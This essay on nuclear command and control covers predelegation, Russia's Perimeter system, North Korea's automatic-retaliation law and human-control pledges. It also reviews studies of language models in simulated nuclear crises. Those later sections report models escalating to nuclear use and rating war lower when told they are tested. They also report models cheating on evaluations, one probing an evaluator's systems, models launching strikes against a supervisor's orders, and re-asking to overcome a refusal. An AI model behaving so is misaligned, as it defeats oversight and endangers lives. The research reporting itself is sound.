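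Eisenhower tried to keep the permissions narrow. When he reviewed a draft in 1958, he said that delegating authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he did not want senior commanders to pass their authority down without his approval. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* shows that the Strategic Air Command could use its authority only if it had authenticated a nuclear attack on the United States and could not contact the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under the parallel instructions in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the commander had to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. The ability to recall bombers was a useful safeguard in 1959, but missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

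The limits may not have held. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time, later wrote that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, lost contact with Washington for part of every day. According to Ellsberg, Felt had therefore given similar authority to his subordinates, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with him. If Ellsberg was right, an ordinary radio failure could have left a fairly junior admiral free to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

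Some officials thought predelegation was dangerous but kept it in place. President Kennedy kept the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuba crises, despite Bundy's warning. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions, which were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

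### Four decades of secrecy

Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would learn of the instructions and try to restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower was less worried, because he intended to show the instructions to only six or seven commanders, each of whom would certify that nobody else had seen them.

The secret became a problem in the 1964 presidential campaign. After the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, talked about predelegation, Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had renewed it that March. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. A historian mentioned the instructions in print in 1983, but the government first released documents confirming them in 1998, after years of requests from the National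 Security Archive. The government released the main instructions in 2001 but withheld parts of them, apparently because they related to current war plans.

This secrecy may have protected the alliance, but it undermined the main reason for predelegation. As Ellsberg pointed out, an enemy who doesn't know that commanders can retaliate on their own may still believe that killing the president would prevent retaliation. Voters also had no chance to object, since their leaders told them that only the president could start a nuclear war.

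It is unclear whether or when the practice ended. Knight-Boyle dates the last formal permission to 1992, but unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* said in 1998 that some elements still existed.

### How Perimeter works

Soviet planners had the same fear. In the 1970s they began designing a system to retaliate after an American strike had killed the leadership. Its official name was Perimeter, and people often call it the Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* adds the conditions the system checks. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

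1. In a crisis, the General Staff switches the system on by sending a special radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors look for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet, now Russian, soil.
3. If they find one, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff. If the link works and there are no further signs of attack for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, since someone who can order retaliation is presumably alive.
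4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. A launch order goes by radio to command rockets, which may be as far as 600 miles away. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order, and the nuclear missiles fire without any action by their own crews.

The best evidence for the last step is a test on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, and the launches looked routine. By Blair's account, the first missile was a command rocket that relayed a launch order to the second, which flew from Kazakhstan to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

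The test showed that a rocket could launch a distant missile without the missile's crew, but not that sensors could start the process, because there was no nuclear explosion for them to detect.

### Does anyone in the bunker have a choice?

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the command rockets could ever launch without a human decision. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises interviews that researchers working for the Pentagon conducted with several of them in the early 1990s. According to the summary, the Soviets considered a trigger that would respond to the light, seismic shock, radiation or change in air density from a nuclear explosion. General Andrian Danilevich said they judged such systems too dangerous and unreliable and stopped developing them. Several others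 said the automatic trigger was in place but would be turned on only in a crisis.

Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, gave the most specific testimony, saying that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records that his institute's director and the party official in charge of military industry both approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted, and it was never built. Surikov's account seems the most credible because he worked on the project, named the people who stopped it, and had no obvious reason to deny that his own design had succeeded. But it rests on an interviewer's notes of a conversation several years after the events.

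Most later accounts put people in the bunker, but the accounts disagree about how many people there are and how much they decide. Blair described a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automatic. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* describes relatively junior duty officers who would press the button under certain conditions, according to The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a magazine article, wrote of "a single man". If that is right, a system meant to keep working after one leader's death would give sole authority to an almost unknown officer.

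Accounts that include a bunker crew describe a partly automated system. Equipment determines whether an attack has happened and whether the leadership is gone, and the crew then decides whether to launch, knowing little beyond what the equipment reports. For the magazine article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson (2009) interviewed Valery Yarynich, a specialist in Russian command systems, and asked what he would do if he were alone in the bunker with a checklist and every sign that his country had been destroyed. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

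Perimeter probably still exists. Yarynich said Russia was continually upgrading it, and a Russian news agency report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized* also described it as modernised.

### Waiting out a warning or misreading an explosion

Perimeter may make a hasty launch less likely. A leader who receives a doubtful warning and fears dying before the missiles land has a strong reason to fire at once. With Perimeter switched on, that leader can wait, because retaliation would follow if the attack turned out to be real. Yarynich and another of Thompson's sources said this was its purpose. In a passage reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Thompson wrote that the Soviets had "built a system to deter themselves". This would also explain why they could keep it secret, since calming Soviet leaders only required that Moscow know about it, whereas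 frightening the Americans would have required making it public.

But the system could also start a war that no leader wanted. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a RAND study of accidental war, treats the Dead Hand wrongly indicating an attack as one of three main ways in which Russia and the United States might inadvertently start a nuclear exchange. This could happen even if the sensors worked correctly. A terrorist bomb or an accident with a Russian warhead near Moscow could produce a real nuclear explosion and also cut the link to the General Staff. A single event could therefore satisfy both checks, even though they look independent.

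Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose that a serious crisis brings a 1% chance of a convincing false warning, and that a leader who receives one would launch 10% of the time without Perimeter but only 5% of the time with it. Perimeter then prevents a mistaken launch in one crisis out of 2,000:

1% × (10% − 5%) = 0.05%.

Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that something other than an enemy attack sets off the sensors, that half of these events cut the link as well, and that the bunker crew would launch half the time. Perimeter then causes a mistaken launch in one crisis out of 4,000:

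0.1% × 50% × 50% = 0.025%.

On these figures, the system prevents twice as many mistaken launches as it causes. Without the crew, it would cause as many as it prevents. If leaders did not trust it enough to wait, it would prevent none and still cause some. Nobody outside Russia knows the true numbers. But the case for Perimeter depends on leaders behaving differently because they have it, and there is no public record of a leader doing so.

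### North Korea's law

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, which is public, provides for automatic retaliation. The law gives the supreme leader all decisive powers over the weapons, but if an attack by hostile forces endangers their command system, it requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that the law also allows pre-emptive nuclear use, including against a state without nuclear weapons.

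The clause is fairly clearly a response to South Korea's open plans to strike the North's leadership in a war. The law can deter such a strike because, unlike Eisenhower's instructions, it is public, and enemies can see that killing the supreme leader would not prevent retaliation.

The law does not define "automatically". The word could refer to a machine, but it could just as well mean that officers must launch without waiting for an order, which would be predelegation. There is no good public evidence that North Korea has anything like Perimeter.

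Its trigger is also much looser than Perimeter's. The leader does not have to be dead, and no nuclear weapon needs to have exploded. A conventional strike on a command bunker might be enough, and perhaps a cyberattack on military communications. In a war, American and South Korean commanders would want to hit such targets early, and might not realise that they had met the condition for a nuclear strike. The law may prevent an attack even if it is a bluff, but if it isn't, some of the most ordinary moves in a conventional war could set off a nuclear strike.

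### Do people believe a machine's threat?

A government might also automate its weapons to make its threats more convincing. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who threatens nuclear war may not be believed, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Automation can make the threat more believable because fear of death would not stop a computer from launching the weapons.

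*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Some were told that Putin kept control of the decision, while others were told that Russia's AI would launch automatically when its sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that Western intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on.

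In the first survey, making the nuclear threat explicit raised from 35% to 56% the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and lowered support for crossing it from 54% to 45%. Each entry in the table compares the two explicit threats, showing how people responded to the automated one relative to the one under Putin's control.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Fear of an accidental launch |
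|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The first survey probably exaggerates the advantage of automation. Participants read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which is close to being told that Russia would carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line from the later surveys, and the results were weaker. Members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether a person or a computer was in control, yet they were still less willing to defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest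 that politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down from one would be easier to explain to voters.

Real governments would also find it harder to gain this advantage, because an enemy might suspect a bluff. In the scenario, intelligence agencies assured participants that the system was on. The scenario also differs from Perimeter because its Russian computer would use nuclear weapons first, in response to conventional forces, to protect a conquest.

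Any credibility gained by automating retaliation comes from giving up the chance to stop it. If a flock of birds or a software fault registered as a NATO aircraft, the system would launch even though nobody had defied Russia. If both sides automated retaliation, neither could back down to avoid nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are not a reason to build such systems. They also found that explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, made the British public more afraid of Russia and more willing to spend on defence.

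Some strategists want to automate retaliation instead. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated, AI-based response system because hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave leaders too little time to respond. Perimeter was originally meant for the same purpose, and their proposal has the same weakness, because a president without enough time to check a warning wouldn't have enough time to check the machine either.

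### What governments have promised

Since 2022 most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the wording of their promises varies a good deal. Most of the quotations in the table come from the Arms Control Association. The General Assembly's text comes from *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the association's director.

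| Pledge | Central wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Information, decision and launch |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the president's decision |
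| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" | Command systems that use AI |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| United States, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and launch |
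| Russia, 2026 (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Nuclear weapons in general |

The 2022 paper is the broadest of these pledges because it covers the information that leads to a decision as well as the decision itself. The Biden administration repeated the idea in its nuclear strategy that October, and the final document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea used almost the same words. The statement by Biden and Xi is narrower, since it would allow a computer to detect an attack, judge it genuine and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision.

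The Trump administration's version keeps a human in the loop "in all cases" but drops the phrase "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy, and it may be only that. Read literally, though, the older text required a person at every important step, while one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new one. Kimball notes a clearer retreat in a 2023 declaration on military AI. The American draft included the commitment on nuclear weapons, but the published version leaves it out.

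Russia's wording is the vaguest, because a "decisive role" for people leaves room for machines to have some other role. In its report, Russia also promises strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders, but Perimeter is meant for use when those leaders are dead. Russia could reply that its leaders exercise their judgement when they switch it on.

Britain promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, which seems to rule out leaving the decision to either soldiers or machines. Yet a prime minister's letter of last resort may leave the choice to a submarine commander. China's arms control paper of November 2025 calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" and for people to take ultimate responsibility.

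In October 2025, Su and colleagues found that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on keeping humans in control. Russia and India have since published one. The Arms Control Association lists none for Israel or North Korea, whose law comes closest to an open promise of automatic launch.

### What the pledges leave open

Governments have not agreed on what human control means. Su and colleagues warn that one country may take it to mean that a human must approve a launch (a human "in the loop"), and another that a human can only stop one (a human "on the loop"). Under the second definition, even a fully automatic Perimeter might count as under human control if an officer could switch it off. Pakistan has endorsed "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Russia opposes putting that phrase into international agreements on military AI,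 arguing that it has no clear legal definition. The objection is fair, but Russia's own phrase, "decisive role", is no more precise.

Nobody can check whether a state is keeping its promise. Kimball (2026) complains in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that there are no accountability mechanisms and that the nuclear-armed states have held no sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice. Verification would be difficult even if they did. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether a computer can send a launch order, and a state could change its software after an inspector left. The General Assembly's resolution is not binding and only urges states to adopt national policies.

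The pledges also set no limit on AI that warns or advises. Several require a person to be involved in informing a decision, but none restricts how much of the information may come from a machine. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to how the command analyses data. Faster analysis might give a leader more time to think. But Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train such systems well, and that people may be unable to tell how a system reached its conclusion. A leader with a few minutes to decide may accept the conclusion without questioning it, a tendency known as automation bias.

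Kimball proposes more specific rules. Governments would keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch systems, not use AI to select nuclear targets, report regularly on the AI they use, and allow independent audits. The physical separation would be the most valuable of these because it would rule out a fully automatic system, however each government defined human control. It might also be easier to inspect than software. But a state that fears a decapitation strike may want to connect warning to launch for the same reason the Soviet Union considered it.

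None of the pledges requires more than one human to make the decision. A decision by a lone officer in Perimeter's bunker would satisfy most of them, as would one by a general acting under Eisenhower's instructions. Kimball worries about irrational behaviour by the few leaders with sole authority, but his proposals would leave that authority with them.

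## Language models as decision-makers in simulated nuclear crises

Most nuclear-armed states have promised that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, yet many of the failings that make such decisions dangerous are human. A machine doesn't feel fear, fatigue or anger and has no career to save, so it might judge more objectively.

### The case for a machine's judgement

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made this argument for battlefield robots. A soldier under threat has a reason to fire before being sure of the target, but a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire or move closer to check. It also will not take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin pointed out that people under stress tend to dismiss information that doesn't fit what they already believe. He expected robots to follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

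The argument for handing decisions to AI may be even stronger when a leader has six minutes to respond to a warning. A computer can process far more sensor data in that time than a person can. It can also treat 2 million deaths as twenty times worse than 100,000, which participants in the Iran surveys seem not to have done. Engineers could test it in thousands of simulated crises before giving it any authority, but nobody can test a president that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns against a race to build advanced AI, but accepts that handing decisions to AI could make them more rational.

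Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are more likely to advise on a nuclear decision than to make it. But experiments that put them in charge are a good way to test whether they would judge better than people.

### Payne's tournament

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five language models run countries in a wargame. All five escalated in hard-to-predict ways, and in some cases used nuclear weapons, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed when the scenario was changed, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026).

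Those models are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it would do, and then chose its actual move. Both sides chose at the same time, from about 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A side could win outright by gaining enough territory. To imitate the confusion of war, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that made the move learned it was an accident.

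At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and shows of force. The 95% in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) can mislead because it is also the share of games in which both sides made such signals.

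All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and Claude never reached it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule escalated the actions it had chosen, a final nuclear warning and a campaign of tactical strikes. No model ever used any of the eight options for giving way, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender, although losing models sometimes fought less hard.

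The models often justified escalation as protecting their credibility. Claude, playing against a copy of itself, wrote that if it backed down "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", then chose a large campaign of nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2 described its own strikes as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater" on the same turn that an accident escalated them to all-out war. Gemini threatened its rival's cities and wrote, "we either win together or perish together".

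GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in scenarios without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, this looks a lot like gambling for resurrection, except that the model would be trying to avoid a final defeat rather than the loss of office.

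### Why later tests gave such different rates

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and repeated every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

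Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, devised a harsher test and presented it as a board game because several models had refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that could not strike back. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians, and it stated that the country's leaders expected a win.

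Nine models played three versions of the game 30 times in each of four languages. Five of them launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every version and language, even when their side was winning easily. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when its side was winning or level, but it launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing.

| Study | What the models did | How often they used nuclear weapons |
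|---|---|---|
| Payne | Led rival nuclear powers through crises of up to 40 turns | In 20 of 21 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended one of five actions in a written scenario | In under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Made the last move against a defenceless rival | In 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, version and language |

These results are less contradictory than they look. Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Suppose each side in a 15-turn game had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, independently of what had happened before. The chance of at least one use in the game would be

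1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

Incentives probably explain part of the remaining gap. Payne and Touchent set up contests that a model could win, while Jensen and colleagues asked only for a recommendation.

### What a simulation can show

None of these models faced real consequences, and an invented crisis between "Alpha" and "Beta" does not look much like a real one. Compared with how it would act in a real crisis, a model may be more willing to use nuclear weapons if its prompt resembles a game and less willing if the prompt resembles a safety test.

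Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured how telling models they are being tested changes their willingness to start a war. Twenty recent models rated that willingness from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios that varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The average for one version of Gemini fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

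The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because success and public support lost influence. The weight that models gave to civilian deaths did not clearly rise overall. Chupilkin does not take this as proof of deception, but a tester who saw only the lower ratings would probably overestimate how cautious the models were.

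Most tests are less obvious, but models may recognise them anyway. Anthropic's 2026 risk report says models may do this more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Monitoring models outside tests may also be getting harder. The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI are weakening.

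Good behaviour in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in a real crisis, and none of the percentages is a forecast. Some bad results, such as inconsistency, are harder to dismiss. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next gives unreliable advice, whether or not it detects that it is being tested.

### Inherited errors and false alarms

Machines lack some human causes of error, as Arkin argues, but they have others. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An aide might notice that a president is drunk or furious, but there may be no outward sign that a model is about to give an unusual answer.

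The answers also depended on which country the models were advising. In the same scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea and about 10% of the time for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take them into account. In a sample of longer answers, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

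The effect of language is harder to defend. When its side was already winning in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then gave the model the same English prompt but told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but could not inspect the training data. The Japanese answers may well be wiser, but an objective judge would reach them in either language.

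Payne similarly suggests that the models readily use tactical weapons because their training data includes Cold War writing that treats these weapons as usable. If that is right, a machine can repeat the assumptions of people who planned for nuclear war even if it feels no anger.

A machine may also trust a false report. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that AI often performs much worse in conditions unlike its training, and that these failures can be hard to detect. Their examples, such as a system trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, are mostly illustrations. But the concern applies strongly to nuclear warning, because there are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train on. Rendall and colleagues add that an enemy could manipulate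 a model with carefully designed inputs.

Petrov doubted the missile warning partly because he knew the satellites were unreliable. A model could use the same information if someone supplied it, but it might not act on its doubts. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened an all-out nuclear attack on the same turn. The accidents in these games also resembled false alarms, because the rival saw an escalation that nobody had intended. After one accident, Gemini wrote that it would use its new reputation as a "madman" to keep the territory it had gained, and it did not try to correct the rival's impression.

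### Whose aims a machine serves

A machine could acquire aims that its owners did not intend, even though it has no wealth or political office to protect. The AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 tests each and found that all five sometimes broke the rules to complete a task, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When a faulty test was impossible to complete, one model tried to get into the institute's own computer systems. More capable models did not cheat more often, so the institute thinks the cheating comes mostly from how developers train them.

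*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. The institute does not believe the models were trying to deceive anyone. The behavior looks more like excessive pursuit of an assigned goal than self-interest, but it could still be disastrous in a system that controls weapons.

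A more immediate problem is that a machine may faithfully serve whoever trains or instructs it. Payne suspects that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, though he cannot prove it from outside the company. Instructions can also give a model a leader's self-interest. In one game, Claude accepted a high risk of escalation partly because looking weak "would end my personal legacy". One of the leaders' profiles listed legacy as a main concern. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), researchers gave an AI a weighted list of Russian priorities and had it play Russia against people from NATO countries. Someone else could presumably have made it play NATO by giving it a different list.

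In the political bias model's terms, a leader with a bias of 2 could tell a machine to count the gains from war twice. The machine might then calculate perfectly and still recommend a war against the country's interests. The recommendation could even make matters worse by making the leader's self-interest look neutral.

Small changes to a language model's instructions may make it more likely to threaten or launch a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a nuclear strike. For three of the eight models, this increased the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 4 to 8 percentage points. Whoever can edit the prompt therefore has some control over the decision, even without formal authority to make it.

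### A thousand copies of one model

If a government tries to guard against errors by giving many copies of one model the same prompt and data, the copies are likely to make the same mistakes because they have the same training. Their answers would differ only because of some randomness in how the model produces each one.

Suppose that for a particular false alarm, a model recommends launching in 60% of runs. With three copies, the majority would wrongly recommend launching

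3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³ ≈ 65%

of the time. With 1,001 copies, the majority would be practically certain to get it wrong. If the model recommended launching in only 40% of runs, the same large majority would almost certainly get it right. Adding copies averages out the randomness and leaves the tendency they all share, so a thousand copies amount to one decision-maker with steadier habits.

Requiring all the copies to agree would stop the false alarm, but it would also block almost every valid order. If each of 1,000 copies independently approved a valid order 99% of the time, they would all approve it only about once in 23,000 times.

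A leader could also exploit the randomness. A president who wants a different answer from a minister has to persuade or replace that person, but can simply ask a model again. If a model refuses a reckless order 90% of the time, the chance that it agrees at least once in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Any rule that relied on a model's consent would have to limit how many times the leader could ask for it, and someone other than the leader would have to keep count.

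Copies of the same model do not necessarily cooperate. When two copies of Claude led opposing countries in Payne's tournament, their game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 avoided nuclear use for 40 turns. One game per model is weak evidence, but if two enemies relied on the same model, its tendencies might largely determine whether a crisis escalated.

### Could several models provide joint consent?

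Working in a group can also make AI systems less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with teams in which a manager divided the work among eight others, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both.

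With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two less capable models and no more than about 5 for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How safely a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

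On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap. This resembles the shirking that Sagan feared among extra guards. Srinivasan and colleagues measured it, but in software agents rather than people.

The study's closest equivalent to requiring a second signature was a rule that agents could not finish their part of the work until a reviewer approved it. This did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did group chats. The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any agent's work, and to give the team a written statement of what safety required.

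Writing hospital software is very different from approving a nuclear strike, and each agent had its own part of the job, whereas people who give joint consent all judge the same order. But the results suggest that adding a second model with the power to refuse may not be enough. The second model would probably also need clear responsibility for the whole decision, so that it could not leave the hard part to the first model.

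Models from different developers should be less alike than copies of one model. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers. Different models can still make the same mistake. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 come from four companies in three countries, and in English all four launched every time against a defenceless rival they were already beating. Requiring Claude Opus 4.6 to agree would have blocked those strikes. But Opus usually launched when its side was losing, which is when a leader has the strongest reasons to gamble.

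The same instructions could also influence every model at once. Chupilkin's extra sentence made all 20 models, from 13 developers, more cautious, but a leader who controlled the prompts could try to make them less cautious. Several models could provide real joint consent only if different people instructed them and the leader could not replace either the people or the models, in which case much of the protection would come from the people.

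## Approving individual killings: strike lists and machine-generated targets

A president who learns of incoming missiles has minutes to decide, but officials often watch suspected terrorists for months before killing them. Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher whom the US government accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda, was on a list of approved targets for more than a year before a drone killed him in Yemen in September 2011. Having that much time weakens the case for leaving the decision to one person or one branch of government.

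### How a name reached the list

Early in Barack Obama's presidency, more than 100 officials met regularly by secure video to discuss whom to kill next. Jo Becker and Scott Shane (2012) reported in the New York Times article *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* that Obama personally approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia and the riskier ones in Pakistan.

In 2013 Obama adopted written rules for strikes outside war zones. Under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), a name went through four steps:

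1. An agency that carried out strikes nominated the person, and its lawyers confirmed that the target was lawful.
2. The agency wrote a profile, which had to note gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. The National Counterterrorism Center wrote a separate assessment.
3. Deputies from eight departments and agencies considered whether the person posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans and whether something short of killing would do.
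4. The heads of those bodies gave their positions. If they all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing after informing the president. If they disagreed, or the target was American, the president decided.

The president therefore did not have to approve every name, although people often assume otherwise. A department that objected could not block a killing, but it could force the president to consider the case. The rules also required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt, and they allowed killing only when capture was not feasible. The president could still authorise a strike outside the rules.

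All these reviewers could make the same mistake because they relied on largely the same intelligence. In January 2015 a drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of them.

### Moving approval towards commanders

President Trump replaced Obama's rules in 2017. Under the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), officials approved "operating principles" for a whole campaign, including the lowest rank that could approve each strike. President Biden brought decisions about named people back to the White House in October 2022. Trump rescinded Biden's rules on 30 January 2025 and restored his own, which the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) describes as the current framework.

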